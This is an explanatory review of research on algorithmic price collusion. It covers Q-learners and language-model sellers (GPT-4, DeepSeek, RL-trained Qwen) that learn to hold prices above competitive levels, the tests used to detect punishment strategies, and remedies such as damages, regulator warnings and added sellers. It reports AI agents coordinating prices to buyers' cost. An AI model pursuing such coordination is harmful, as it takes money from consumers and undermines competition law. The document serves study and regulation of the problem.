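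Calvano and colleagues ruled out this explanation for their own result by holding the strategies fixed during the test. In this example, Alice and Bob would not react to a price cut if their estimates were fixed. An investigator who can only watch a live market cannot make the same check.

### High prices without memory

Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023), in *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, showed how much the updating rule can affect prices. Their two sellers had no memory and gave no weight to the future, so neither could punish the other. The product cost 2 to make, buyers would pay up to 10, and the competitive price was 2.03 or 2.13. When the sellers updated only their estimate of what the price they had charged would earn, the median final price over 100 runs was 8.34 and the lowest was 5.06. When they also calculated what every other price would have earned, all 100 runs ended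 at 2.13, after about 105 periods instead of several thousand.

The second rule requires a seller to know its rival's price and how demand works, but Asker and colleagues found that much less knowledge also helps. A seller that knows only that demand falls as its price rises can rule out some of its estimates, and this lowered prices far more effectively than random experiments did. Having more competitors also helped. With the simple rule, prices ended above the competitive level in every run with two sellers, in 12% of runs with five and in almost none with ten.

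Other economists have also blamed the learning process. According to *Learning to Charge More* (2025), Abada and Lambin attribute seemingly collusive prices to imperfect exploration, while Banchio and Mantegazza point to errors that two learners make at the same time. In the small example above, Alice and Bob give up on the lower price together, so neither discovers that the other could be undercut.

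Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, replied that collusion is "genuine" when punishment sustains the high prices and "spurious" when the sellers are only missing a chance to earn more. They traced the spurious kind to how the sellers in Asker and colleagues' study explored prices. Those sellers began with estimates above any profit they could earn, so each price they tried earned less than estimated and they moved on to another. They stopped exploring once a price earned more than their estimates for the others.

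In a similar market with a cost of 1 and a monopoly price of 2, Calvano and colleagues compared this method with random exploration. Sellers without memory charged high prices under the first method, but under random exploration they almost always charged about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. Sellers that remembered the last period and explored at random competed when they cared little about the future and earned over 80% of the monopoly profit when they cared a lot. This is good evidence that bad exploration does not explain every high price, but it does not prove that the patient sellers' strategies could deter a determined rival.

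### Does the punishment deter anyone?

Forcing an algorithm to cut its price for one period tests only one way of cheating. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) reports that den Boer and colleagues found strategies that produce the same pattern of cut, response and recovery without being an equilibrium or a punishment scheme. A full test would consider every possible deviation. Den Boer and colleagues did this for a market with two prices, but with 15 prices there are too many strategies to list.

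Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners in the market Calvano and colleagues had used in 2020, and prices ended about two-thirds of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. They then fixed one seller's strategy and calculated the most profitable reply to it. Undercutting for one period was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, much as in the original study, but switching to the most profitable reply raised a seller's discounted profit by 17.5% on average. Both sellers were already playing their most profitable reply in only one pair.

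The two results differ because they assume different behavior after the first price cut. In the original test, the seller that undercuts returns to its learned strategy in the next period, which often means joining the price war. A seller that knew its rival's strategy could choose a better price in every later period, and could cut again whenever that was profitable. The Q-learners had not found such plans because they had almost stopped experimenting by the time their strategies settled. By the definition of enforcement used here, these sellers enforce high prices against a single price cut but usually not against a rival that plans ahead.

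This matters for how long the high prices would last. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues calculated that their sellers lost only about 0.2% of profit by playing imperfectly in the situations they normally reached, and concluded that even a clever opponent could gain very little from them. If the newer calculation is right, a company could earn much more by replacing its Q-learner with a program that had studied the rival's. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also trained five pairs by a procedure closer to the original and still found a possible gain of 10.4%, so shorter or different training explains only part of the gap.

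Some of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's other evidence against punishment is weaker. When they forced a seller to raise its price instead of cutting it, the rival still responded with a cut in 960 of the 1,024 pairs. Punishment could still explain this, even though a cartel would have little reason to punish a price increase, because grim trigger reacts to any departure from the agreed price, as Calvano and colleagues had pointed out in 2023. In 89% of pairs, the sellers' fixed strategies led them back to the same prices from all 225 situations. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso take this as a sign that the return to high prices is automatic, but a punishment that ends in forgiveness would also lead back to cooperation from any situation.

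Both groups found that a seller's strategy works mainly with the partner it trained with. When Calvano and colleagues paired sellers from different runs, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. It rose again as the new partners adapted, which took less than a tenth of the original training time. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did the same with learning switched off, the price index fell from 0.67 to 0.13. A regulator might therefore break up the coordination for a while if it could make companies change or retrain their algorithms, but the new pairs could learn it again.

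### Sellers with neural networks

A table treats 1.58 and 1.62 as unrelated actions. A deep Q-network uses a neural network to estimate profits for similar prices together, so each result also changes the estimates for nearby prices. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, describes an experiment in which deep Q-networks played the same market as the tabular sellers. They learned to raise prices faster but ended up with slightly lower profits, somewhat closer to the competitive level. When a deep Q-network played against a tabular seller, it exploited that seller instead of colluding with it.

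*Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) describes simulations by Hettich in which deep Q-learning gave results similar to those of Calvano and colleagues. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) used soft actor-critic, which learns a pricing strategy and an estimate of its value at the same time. In some runs, the sellers learned collusive pricing much faster than Q-learners do, and each seller's strategy was a best response to the other's. Better learning methods can remove the mistakes that keep prices high, but they can also make real collusion easier to learn.

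The same study explains why long exploration can delay collusion. A rival that sets prices at random never retaliates against a price cut, so a seller's best reply is to compete. Until its rival behaves predictably, a seller cannot discover that restraint is more profitable.

### Traders that give up on large orders

Dou, Goldstein and Ji studied Q-learners that trade a financial asset on private information. A large order moves the price against all the informed traders, so they earn more as a group if each trades less. The researchers found two ways the traders could learn this restraint. One was punishment, in which a trader that placed larger orders provoked its rivals into doing the same. The other was what they call over-pruning bias, in which traders abandon large orders after bad luck.

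Suppose a large order earns either 10 or −2 with equal probability, an average of 4, while a small order always earns 3. A trader correctly estimates that the large order is worth 4. With a learning rate of 0.2, a single loss of 2 lowers this estimate to 2.8, and the trader switches to small orders. If it rarely experiments, it may never place enough large orders to correct the estimate. A lucky trade has no lasting effect, because a trader that overestimates large orders keeps placing them and soon corrects the estimate. Over time, traders therefore drop risky actions too often.

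Tran and Yu reran such traders alongside language models. When one trader was forced to deviate, its rivals did not react in the ordinary market and reacted only weakly when there was less random trading. The bias disappeared when the traders calculated what their other possible orders would have earned, the same change that had made the sellers in Asker and colleagues' study compete.

### German petrol stations

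The best-known evidence from a real market comes from Assad and colleagues, who studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing algorithms became widely available in 2017. According to *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024), they found that in local markets with two stations, prices rose when both used algorithms. Asker and colleagues, citing a 2020 version of the study, report that margins rose by up to 38%.

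Assad and colleagues had to infer which stations had adopted algorithms, because companies rarely disclose what software they use. They could not see how a station's program learned or what reward its designer had chosen, or make a station cut its price while holding its rival's strategy fixed. The higher margins could therefore have come from punishment for price cuts, from a learning mistake like the one in the small example, or from software designed to follow a rival's prices.

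These stations are also unlikely to have learned to collude in the way the simulated sellers did, because they changed prices too rarely. According to *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, they did so about once an hour on average. At that rate, the 850,000 periods that Calvano and colleagues' sellers needed with middling settings would take 97 years. A company could train its program in a simulation first, but the program would then compete with a rival it had not trained with. The re-paired sellers needed tens of thousands of further periods to rebuild their coordination, which would still take years at one period an hour. A faster learning method could shorten this, so the petrol stations are better evidence that algorithms can raise prices than that Q-learning raised them.

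### What the reward did not decide

In the simulated pricing markets, each seller was rewarded only for its own profit (λ = 0 and μ = 0), yet final prices ranged from just above cost to nearly the monopoly price. A designer who rewards sellers this way therefore cannot assume that they will either compete or collude. Sellers that explored at random raised their prices much more when the discount factor gave weight to future profits, so the reward still affected prices.

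For language models, this last point depends on how training assigns credit. If training rewards each move only with that round's payoff, as in the experiment by Tennant and colleagues, a seller is unlikely to learn to avoid a price war, even if it is prompted to maximise long-run profit.

Memory limits a language model less than it limits these Q-learners, since the model's context can include many past rounds. GRPO also doesn't keep a table of estimates for each price, so the mistake that trapped Alice and Bob, an old estimate for an unused price that was never corrected, can't occur in the same form. But GRPO has a related weakness. If every attempt in a group charges a high price, the model gets no evidence from that group that a lower price would have earned more.

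Training length and the number of available prices also matter. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso kept training at two million periods and increased the number of prices from 15 to 200, which spread the same experience over many more table cells. The average price index fell from 0.64 to 0.23. A language model can name any price to the cent, but it starts out treating 1.58 and 1.59 as similar to some extent, so the result for tables does not show how quickly a language model would learn to coordinate.

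## Do prompted language models keep prices high, and what stops them?

The sellers in this section are language models prompted to maximise profit and choose a price. They are not trained on their earnings, and their weights stay fixed throughout, so they can learn about a market only from their own records of it. They can start setting prices immediately, whereas the Q-learners in the previous section typically needed hundreds of thousands of periods to learn.

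### GPT-4 in the Q-learners' market

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) made two copies of GPT-4 the sellers in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used, where the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.93. Each run lasts 300 periods. In every period, each seller receives a prompt with its goal, its unit cost, a price ceiling, its notes from the previous period, and both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits for up to 100 past periods. It then rewrites its notes and sets a price. The sellers cannot exchange messages, and the prompt doesn't mention cooperation or retaliation, or that the rival is a computer program.

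The researchers chose GPT-4 because it could price sensibly on its own. As the only seller in a market, it found the most profitable price in all three runs, while the four other models they tried never found it.

The experiment compared two prompts, both of which make long-run profit the top priority. One, called the profit prompt here, adds that the seller should do nothing that undermines profitability. The other, the sales prompt, encourages risky or aggressive experiments and says that undercutting a competitor usually leads to more sales. Each prompt had 21 runs, and the results are averages over the last 50 periods.

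Prices ended above the competitive level with both prompts. With the sales prompt, they averaged 1.69, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices. With the profit prompt, they were clearly higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and total profits came close to the maximum.

When the researchers asked fresh agents whether pricing below a competitor would typically sell more, agents with either prompt answered yes 20 times out of 20. The sales prompt therefore gave the sellers no new information, and its wording must have changed which considerations they acted on.

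The effect of a given phrase is hard to predict. In 12 further runs, Fish and colleagues changed the sales prompt to say that early profit is always better than late profit, which should make a threat of future punishment less effective. The average price barely moved, from 1.689 to 1.685, and the sellers' notes were 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars. The researchers speculate that mentioning the future, even to play it down, made the model consider it more.

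### Planting a worry about price wars

Fish and colleagues searched the sellers' notes to find out why they avoided low prices. Only 239 of about 88,000 sentences mentioned a price war, and nearly all of those were about avoiding one.

A model's notes may not show the real reasons for its actions, so the researchers also edited the notes. They returned each of the 42 runs to an early period, replaced one seller's plans with a sentence such as "Try to avoid drastic drops in our price to prevent a price war", deleted its other notes, and let it set one price. Repeating this for both sellers, periods 2 to 13 and three different sentences gave 3,024 prices to compare with the originals. On average, inserting a worry about price wars raised the price by 0.039. Inserting plans to undercut the rival instead lowered it by 0.038.

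The researchers deleted the other notes in both experiments, so the deletion can't explain the gap of 0.077 between the two results, which must come from the planted sentences. This is good evidence that the written plans influence prices. But the effect on a single price is small, at about 9% of the distance between the competitive and monopoly prices, and it was smaller still (0.020) with the profit prompt. Fish and colleagues suggest that this prompt already inclines the model to avoid price wars, even when its notes don't mention them.

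A seller may fear a price war that its rival would not start. To see how sellers actually responded to each other, Fish and colleagues estimated how each seller's price depended on both sellers' previous prices. With the profit prompt, a seller whose rival had charged 0.10 less cut its own price by about 0.01 in the next period. If the rival kept its price 0.10 lower permanently, the estimates imply that the seller would cut its price by about 0.02 in total. The researchers call this consistent with rewards and punishments, but the response is too small to deter a rival from cutting its price, because the cut would still raise the rival's profit. Under the study's demand formula, two sellers that both charge 1.80 earn 32.7 each per period. If one drops to 1.70 and the other follows only to 1.78, the first earns 34.5.

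These estimates come from ordinary price changes, and a large, sudden cut might provoke a stronger response. Checking this requires forcing a price cut, as in the tests of Q-learners.

### Do other models behave the same way?

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment using the profit prompt and GPT-5.2, set to reason at length. This much more capable model still charged well above the competitive price, with an average of 1.79 and a median of 1.72 over 21 runs. Its average profit was 27.2, compared with 22.3 at the competitive price and 33.7 at the monopoly price. Two sellers that both consistently charged 1.79 would have earned about 32.5 each, so some pairs probably charged unequal prices, or prices high enough to drive buyers away.

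Garra reran the original experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, again with 21 runs per prompt. The profit prompt again led to significantly higher prices than the sales prompt, but prices were lower overall than in the original. With the profit prompt, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price and only one run ended above the monopoly price. With the sales prompt, the average price was below the competitive level, whereas in the original experiment, which used another developer's model, both prompts kept prices high.

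The reproduction also casts doubt on whether responding to a rival's price is a sign of collusion. DeepSeek sellers followed their rival's price changes about twice as closely with the sales prompt as with the profit prompt, even though the sales prompt led to competitive prices. Sellers that compete hard also have reason to match each other's prices.

### When the sellers differ

In most of these markets, the two sellers had the same model and the same prompt, which competing companies often won't have. Fish and colleagues also ran some markets in which the sellers had different prompts. Both sellers still charged more than the competitive price, but the one with the sales prompt charged less than its rival and earned more.

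Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied other differences between sellers, starting from the theory of repeated games. A threat deters a seller only if it cares about the future and if its rival would notice the price cut. Recall the earlier market in which each seller earned 18 by holding back, 20.25 in a round when it cheated, and 16 once both competed. If the rival notices cheating with probability ρ, holding back pays when

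δ ≥ 2.25/(2.25 + 2ρ)

If the rival always notices (ρ = 1), the discount factor δ has to be at least 0.53, as before. If the rival notices only half the time (ρ = 0.5), δ has to be at least 0.69.

The experiments used the same market as Fish and colleagues and a DeepSeek reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. The researchers wrote the discount factor into the prompt, as 0.95 for a patient seller and 0 for a myopic one, for which only the current period should matter. In another condition, one seller could not see its rival's past prices. Each condition had ten runs. Each run ended once prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 periods, or after 1,000 periods.

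| Sellers | Average final price | Above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient | 1.80 | 22% |
| Two myopic | 1.47 | 0% |
| One patient, one myopic | 1.62 | 10% |
| One with less data | 1.58 | 7% |
| One with a smaller model | 1.78 | 21% |
| Three patient | 2.00 | 46% |
| Four patient | 1.63 | 23% |
| Five patient | 1.51 | 15% |

Differences in patience and in data both lowered the high prices, as the theory predicts, but a difference in model size did not. The larger model tended to settle on a high price and the smaller one followed it.

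A prompt controls patience only roughly. In one run that Keppo and colleagues describe, the patient seller charged about 1.65 and the myopic one, told to use a discount factor of 0, charged about 1.60. A seller that ignored the future entirely would have earned the most by charging about 1.55. Still, a discount factor of 0 is a far stronger instruction than the preference for early profit that Fish and colleagues tried, which may explain why only the former lowered prices.

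The last three percentages in the table differ from those in the study, which reports 36%, 11% and 3% and concludes that adding sellers eventually breaks up collusion. They differ because the study compares every group with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. By the study's own demand formula, the competitive price falls to about 1.37 with three sellers, 1.33 with four and 1.31 with five. Measured against these prices, four sellers were about as far above the competitive level as two were. Five sellers never settled on a common price within 1,000 periods, but even the lowest price among them averaged 15% above the competitive level. The study's conclusion is partly right, since coordination was slower and less stable with more sellers.

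When a patient language model faced a Q-learner, the two never settled on a common price. The lower of their final prices averaged only 2% above the competitive level when the Q-learner had stopped learning, and 8% above it when it was still learning. Prices may therefore be harder to coordinate when companies use different kinds of software than when they all use language models.

### How the model connects to the market

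Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that whether prices stay high can also depend on how often a company asks the model for a price and what records it shows the model. They used a harsher market, in which the cheaper seller gets all the buyers and the competitive price is close to cost. Most standard learning algorithms end up at the competitive price in this market, although some need millions of periods.

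In one set-up, modelled on the experiments of Fish and colleagues, the language model sees the raw history of both sellers' prices and sets a price every period. Two such sellers kept prices high even in this market. In the other main set-up, the model sees a summary of past results once every 25 periods and assigns a probability to each possible price. A program then draws prices at random according to those probabilities until the model sets new ones. Two sellers of this kind moved toward the competitive price.

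Bichler and colleagues think raw price histories make it easy for two sellers to recognise and keep to a high price. Summaries mostly show that an attempt at a high price earned little, and the model shifts probability toward lower prices. They also wrote a simple search rule that behaves the same way. It keeps most of its previous probabilities, gives more weight to prices that have recently earned well and tests only a few higher ones. But the two set-ups differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show which difference matters most.

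Prices can stay above cost without becoming stable. When the researchers paired a seller that saw the raw history with one that gave probabilities every period and could not see its rival's prices, the first set a high price and the second learned to charge somewhat less. The first seller occasionally cut its price for a short time to win some sales, then raised it again. This looks more like a repeating cycle than two firms sharing a fixed high price, and a regulator who looked only for stable, equal prices would miss it.

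### Rewriting the prompt for profit

Instead of keeping a prompt fixed or training the model, researchers can have a program improve the prompt based on results. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, Tian (2026) gave two sellers the same strategic advice, which was blank at first. After the sellers played through several markets, another language model read their complete records and rewrote the advice to raise profits. This process repeated for three rounds. Tian did not allow the rewriting model to give specific prices or use the advice to pass secret messages.

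Like reinforcement learning, this process changes the agents based on their results, but it changes only text that anyone can read. Removing the advice restores the original agent.

Each seller's goal is its own profit, but because both sellers receive the same advice, the process is closer to using a team reward. A revision raises average profit only if it raises the sellers' combined profit, so advice that merely shifts profit from one seller to the other gains nothing. Nothing in the process favours buyers. A company that optimised a prompt only for its own seller might instead find advice that exploits the rival.

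The sellers charged more than the competitive price even without advice. Optimisation did not significantly change their total profit in any round, but it did bring each seller's profit closer to its monopoly level. That gap also depends on how evenly the sellers share the profit. For example, if the monopoly profit is 34 each, sellers that earn 40 and 20 miss it by an average of 10, while sellers that earn 30 each miss it by 4, although the total is 60 in both cases.

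The improvement after three rounds was statistically significant (p = 0.03), but Tian compared several rounds on two measures, so one result at this level is weak evidence. Prices also became visibly steadier. The final advice recommended keeping a stable discount from the rival's price, avoiding exactly equal prices and working out the limits of what the market would bear.

In new markets with different demand, sellers with the optimised advice again kept prices steady and high, so the advice was not a set of answers memorised from the first markets. But sellers without advice already charged high prices, so this result is better evidence that the advice makes coordination steadier than that it raises prices.

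### A warning, a penalty and a new seller

After reproducing the prompt effect, Garra tested three remedies. The first added a warning to the prompt that an antitrust regulator was monitoring the market and that sustained high prices might lead to penalties. The second subtracted expected damages from each seller's profit without changing the prompt. The third added a seller that set random prices between about 1.43 and 1.52. Garra ran each combination of prompt and remedy seven times.

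| Remedy | Average price, profit prompt | Price index, profit prompt | Runs above the competitive price, profit prompt | Average price, sales prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 0.57 | 7 of 7 | 1.40 |
| Warning | 1.58 | 0.24 | 6 of 7 | 1.45 |
| Expected damages | 1.51 | 0.08 | 3 of 7 | 1.43 |
| New seller | 1.33 | −0.37 | 0 of 7 | 1.29 |

The damages depended on how far and for how long prices stayed above the competitive level. Each period, a program estimated the chance that a regulator would detect the overcharging, based mainly on average prices over the last 25 periods. It multiplied this chance by a running total of the seller's recent overcharges to set the damages. For two sellers that held the monopoly price, damages would cut profits from 33.7 each to 17.4, below the 22.3 each would earn by competing.

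The warning did not change the profit figures, so a seller that reviewed its records would still find that high prices had been most profitable. The seller's prompt also still made profit the top priority. With damages, the records showed high prices earning less. The sellers could respond to this without knowing the cause, and Garra found no clear sign in their notes that they had noticed a regulator.

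That probably explains most of the difference, but not how far prices fell. Moderate overcharging was still profitable after damages. If both sellers had charged 1.65, each would have kept about 26.9, well above the competitive profit. A perfectly coordinated pair would have stayed near that price, but the average was 1.51. Perhaps the sellers tried high prices, saw poor results and never found the profitable middle range. Better or longer-running agents might find it.

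The evidence that damages work better than the warning is also weak. The study's statistical tests compare the two prompts under each remedy, not the remedies with each other. If the two remedies worked equally well, chance would produce a gap in favour of damages at least as large as 6 runs against 3 about 13% of the time. The warning also gave neither the size of the penalty nor the chance of one. But the result agrees with the earlier experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, in which fines greatly reduced market division and a written ban did not.

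Some instructions do change how sellers behave. Keppo and colleagues report that sellers based on GPT-5-mini responded when the prompt told them to avoid collusion. In Garra's markets, replacing the profit prompt with the sales prompt lowered the average price from 1.73 to 1.40, further than either the warning or the damages did. Lu and colleagues got a similar result by telling GPT-4o that undercutting increases sales. Advice on how to make money may affect a seller more than a prohibition, because it doesn't conflict with the goal of maximising profit. The difficulty for a regulator is that companies write the prompts and earn more when prices are high.

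The new seller lowered prices the most, from 1.73 to 1.33. Ordinary competition accounts for only about a fifth of this fall, since a third seller reduces the competitive price for the other two from 1.47 to 1.39. The new seller also seems to have distracted the other two from each other. They mentioned price wars in their notes about 11 times per run, compared with about 38 without any remedy, 36 with the warning and 48 with damages. The figure of 38 assumes that the count without a remedy covers all 42 runs of the reproduction.

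But the original sellers overreacted. By the study's demand formula, they earned about 12.4 each at a price of 1.33 and could have earned about 13.9 each at 1.39. A more capable model might correct that mistake, which would remove part of the gain to buyers. A regulator can't simply add a company to a market, although it can block mergers that would remove one.

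## Does reinforcement learning teach language-model sellers to enforce high prices?

Tran and Yu trained small language models to set prices and rewarded each one only for its own profit. Models that trained with copies of themselves learned to charge close to the competitive price. Training with either of two kinds of scripted rival taught the main model to charge slightly more than a monopolist would, but only one kind also taught it to respond to a price cut. The model's responses made a 10% cut unprofitable in four of nine training runs.

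### How the researchers trained the sellers

The market is the one from the original Q-learning experiments, with a unit cost of 1, a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.93. In each period, the model reads a description of the market and the results of the last eight periods, then replies with a price. The main model was Qwen3-0.6B, which has about 600 million weights, and the researchers repeated some of the training with Qwen3 models of up to four billion weights and with Llama-3.2-1B.

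Training used GRPO with groups of eight sessions, each 16 periods long. Each price earned credit for the profit in its own period and all later profits in the session, with a discount factor of 0.9. Sellers can learn to punish rivals only if later profits count, because punishment usually lowers profit now and raises it later. The control sellers were myopic, meaning their prices earned credit only for the current period's profit.

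The researchers varied the discount factor and the training partner, which was a copy of the seller, a program that copied the seller's prices, or a program that cheated. They then paired each trained seller with a copy of itself for 40 sessions of 100 periods.

### Copying a market to test for punishment

Suppose two sellers have settled at a price of 1.81. The researchers copy the whole market, including both sellers' histories and the random draws that will influence their next replies. In the copy, they cut one seller's price by 10%, to 1.63, for one period, and then let both markets continue.

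Because the two markets share the same random draws, any difference between them should come from the cut. The response is 1 if the rival matches the cut in full, charging 1.63 in the next period of the copied market and 1.81 in the original, and 0 if it charges 1.81 in both.

Even a seller that only wants to earn as much as possible this period lowers its price when its rival does. In this market, its cut is 0.29 to 0.44 times the rival's, so a response has to be clearly larger than that to be evidence of punishment.

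The researchers also check whether the price cut was profitable. They add up the discounted profits of the seller that cut its price, over the period of the cut and the next four to eight periods, and subtract what the same seller earned in the undisturbed market. If the difference is positive, the rival's response was too weak to deter the cut.

To check the pairing, the researchers ran the test without any price cut. An open model gave the same reply in both markets in 94–98% of calls. A model hosted by OpenAI did so in only 23–45% of calls, because the company doesn't guarantee repeatable randomness. Results for OpenAI's hosted models are therefore noisier.

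They also tried the audit on sellers known to punish price cuts. They told Qwen3-8B to hold the monopoly price and to answer any cut by charging the competitive price for one period. Its response was 1.72, and the response of Q-learners trained in the usual way was 1.3. The cut lost money in both cases.

### Placebos and a change of currency

The myopic sellers are a control, because a seller that ignores the future has no reason to punish a rival for cutting its price. If they reach the same prices as forward-looking sellers, or react to a price cut just as strongly, the threat of punishment can't explain the high prices.

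Another test multiplies every amount of money in the market by ten, as if the sellers had switched currency. The competitive price becomes 14.7 and the monopoly price 19.3. The competition itself is unchanged, so a seller that responds to market conditions should charge ten times as much. But a seller that always adds 0.50 to its cost charges 1.50 in the original market, slightly above the competitive price, and 10.50 in the rescaled one, far below it. Its price index drops from 0.06 to −0.94.

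A seller that always doubles its cost would pass the change-of-currency test, although its rule is just as mechanical. The test can expose some fixed rules but can't prove that a seller has a strategy.

### Results by training partner

The table shows the first training run of each kind, with every seller paired with a copy of itself. The last column gives the gain from a 10% price cut, as a percentage of one period's competitive profit.

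| Training partner | Credit | Price | Response to the cut | Gain from the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of itself | Later profits count | 1.50 | 0.00 | −8% |
| Copy of itself | Myopic | 1.47 | 0.03 | −19% |
| Program that copies prices | Later profits count | 2.00 | 0.00 | +39% |
| Program that copies prices | Myopic | 1.48 | 0.02 | −16% |
| Program that cheats | Later profits count | 2.00 | 1.00 | −18% |
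| Program that cheats | Myopic | 1.50 | 0.03 | −17% |

Cutting a price that is already near the competitive level loses money even if the other seller doesn't respond, so a loss alone doesn't show enforcement. Only the seller in the fifth row charged a high price, responded to the cut and made it unprofitable.

### Training with a copy

Before training, Qwen3-0.6B typically charged more than 8 and earned about an eighth of the competitive profit. Fifty updates of self-play lowered its price to about the competitive level. The trained model charged 1.50 in all but two of 8,000 cases, regardless of its rival's price. Llama-3.2-1B also learned to charge a price near the competitive level and did not respond to price cuts.

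This matches what Piche and colleagues found when they trained each model on its own return, except that here the selfish outcome benefits the buyers. A copy never undercuts in any regular way, so the sellers had little chance to learn how to respond to a price cut. In a run with larger groups, the rewards also gave the sellers nothing to learn from from update 39 onwards, because every session in a group charged the same prices and so all the advantages were zero.

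Reinforcement learning without a language model can give a similar result. Bichler and colleagues found that two sellers trained with PPO reached the competitive region in their harsher market, where the cheaper seller gets every buyer. Prices sometimes ended higher when a PPO seller faced a different algorithm. On a scale from cost (0) to the highest allowed price (1), the market price ended at 0.25 against UCB, an algorithm that favours prices it has rarely tried, and at 0.46 against a rival that chose its best reply to recently observed prices.

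Fixed habits can look like collusion. Tran and Yu also used self-play to train Qwen3-0.6B to trade an asset on private information, in a market where a cartel would hold back its orders. In two separate runs, the model learned to set its order equal to the asset value given in its prompt, and the traders ignored each other. In the market with a lot of random trading by others, this habit looked like a cartel and earned 15% more than the competitive profit. In the market with half as much random trading, it was far too aggressive and earned only 30% of the competitive profit.

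### Training with a rival that copies prices

The first scripted rival plays tit-for-tat. It opens at the monopoly price and then charges whatever the seller charged in the previous period. A price cut therefore wins the seller extra buyers only until the rival copies it. The seller in effect sets both prices, so it earns the most by keeping its own near the monopoly level.

Sellers credited for later profits learned to hold the monopoly price against this program and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. The myopic seller undercut the program until prices reached the competitive level. The sellers differed only in their discount factor, so this is good evidence that credit for later profits affects the prices they learn to set.

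When the researchers paired the forward-looking seller with a copy of itself, both charged exactly twice their cost every time. Neither reacted when the other cut its price by 10%, so the cut was profitable. The other two training runs gave the same result. These sellers had learned to avoid punishment but not to punish price cuts themselves, probably because the program never cut its price first during training.

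High prices hurt buyers just as much when sellers don't enforce them. By the standard measure for this demand formula, 100 potential buyers together gain about 71 at the competitive price and 27 at a price of 2.00. The two sellers gain only about 22 of the 44 that buyers lose. But either company could raise its profit by switching to a seller that undercuts, so these high prices would last only until one company did so.

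Other models did not reproduce the result. Qwen3-1.7B learned to charge a few cents less than its rival's last price. Against tit-for-tat, this lowered prices slowly, and the model did well in sessions of 16 periods. Over 100 periods, two copies of the model kept undercutting each other until their prices were below the competitive price. Copies of Llama-3.2-1B undercut each other similarly.

### Training with a rival that cheats

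The second scripted rival normally charges the monopoly price. From the third period on, it has a 50% chance each period to cheat by cutting its price by 10–25%. The seller can deter it with a price war, in which the seller responds the next period with a price at least 0.10 below both the competitive price and the rival's reduced price. The rival then stops cheating for ten periods.

Fighting a price war costs a seller about 27% of a period's competitive profit. Even so, by the researchers' calculation, a seller that holds the monopoly price and answers each of a rival's price cuts with a price war earns 15% more over a session than one that never responds, and 5% more than one that only matches each cut.

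None of the nine Qwen3-0.6B sellers learned to fight price cuts. They learned to match the program's last price, which raised their profit immediately. The program had often returned to 1.93 by the time a seller's lower price took effect, so the seller undercut it. Training reinforced a habit of exploiting a rival that cut its price, and the same habit could punish a copy of the seller that did so.

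In seven of the nine runs, two copies of the trained seller each charged 2.00, as did the sellers trained against tit-for-tat. When the researchers forced one copy to cut its price by 10%, the other matched the cut in full. This made the cut unprofitable in four of these runs, but it was still profitable in the other three. In the remaining two runs, the copies often drove prices down to cost or below. One of these pairs abandoned the high price in the second period, although the seller had behaved like the others during training.

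Prices and profits alone could not have distinguished the sellers that enforced high prices from those that had only learned to avoid punishment. When the researchers put one of each in the same market, both charged 2.00. The tit-for-tat-trained seller lost money when it cut its price, because the cheater-trained seller matched the cut, but a cut by the cheater-trained seller was profitable.

The myopic control is less informative here than in the tit-for-tat experiment. The myopic seller undercut the program almost constantly, which led the program to charge the competitive price instead of cheating. The myopic seller therefore rarely encountered the cuts that the other sellers learned to copy, so the comparison doesn't show what it would have learned from the same experience. When the researchers held both prices at 2.00 and then forced its rival to cut, the myopic seller lowered its own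 price by only 0.11.

### Why small price cuts still pay

Even the four enforcing pairs did not deter every price cut. Suppose both sellers charge 2.00, and one cuts its price for one period and then returns to 2.00, just as its rival copies the cut. The table shows what the seller that cut first gains and then loses per 100 potential buyers, calculated from the market's demand formula. If neither had cut, each would have earned 33.3 per period.

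| Size of cut | New price | Gain in the period of the cut | Loss in the next period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.90 | 5.1 | 4.7 |
| 10% | 1.80 | 8.8 | 9.7 |
| 20% | 1.60 | 9.4 | 19.0 |

A seller gains little more from a 20% price cut than from a 10% cut, but loses about twice as much if the other seller copies it. Small cuts are also profitable because 2.00 is above the monopoly price, so each seller would earn slightly more if both moved to 1.90.

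Whether a 10% price cut is profitable can depend on how many periods the researchers count. If both sellers copy each other's last price, they take turns charging the low price, and the seller that cut first alternates between gaining 8.8 and losing 9.7. This loses money in the long run only if the discount factor is above 0.91. The audit used 0.95 but counted nine periods, so it started and ended on a gain. Relative to one period's competitive profit, the pattern raises that seller's profit by 20% over the nine periods but would lower it by 18% if it continued forever.

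In the four enforcing pairs, prices mostly stayed low after the cut instead of alternating. Eight periods later, the rival's price was still below its old level by 77–100% of the cut. Three of the four results were close to zero, between −6% and −9% of a period's competitive profit, so the effect behind "four of nine" is borderline for cuts of about this size.

A rival that plans ahead could try several small price cuts in a row, which the audit did not test. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that Q-learners could deter a single cut without deterring the most profitable plan, and the same may be true of the language-model sellers.

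### The price war that the models rarely tried

The cheating program was meant to make punishment worth learning, and a price war would have been well rewarded. Early in a session, answering one cheat with a price war instead of matching it would have raised the seller's later profits by about one period's competitive profit. But each of the nine sellers started a price war in only 5 to 23 of its roughly 40,000 responses to cheating.

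Before any training, larger models did not fight more often than smaller ones. Four Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion weights fought only twice in 31,543 answers, and Llama models with one and three billion weights fought in 1.5% of theirs.

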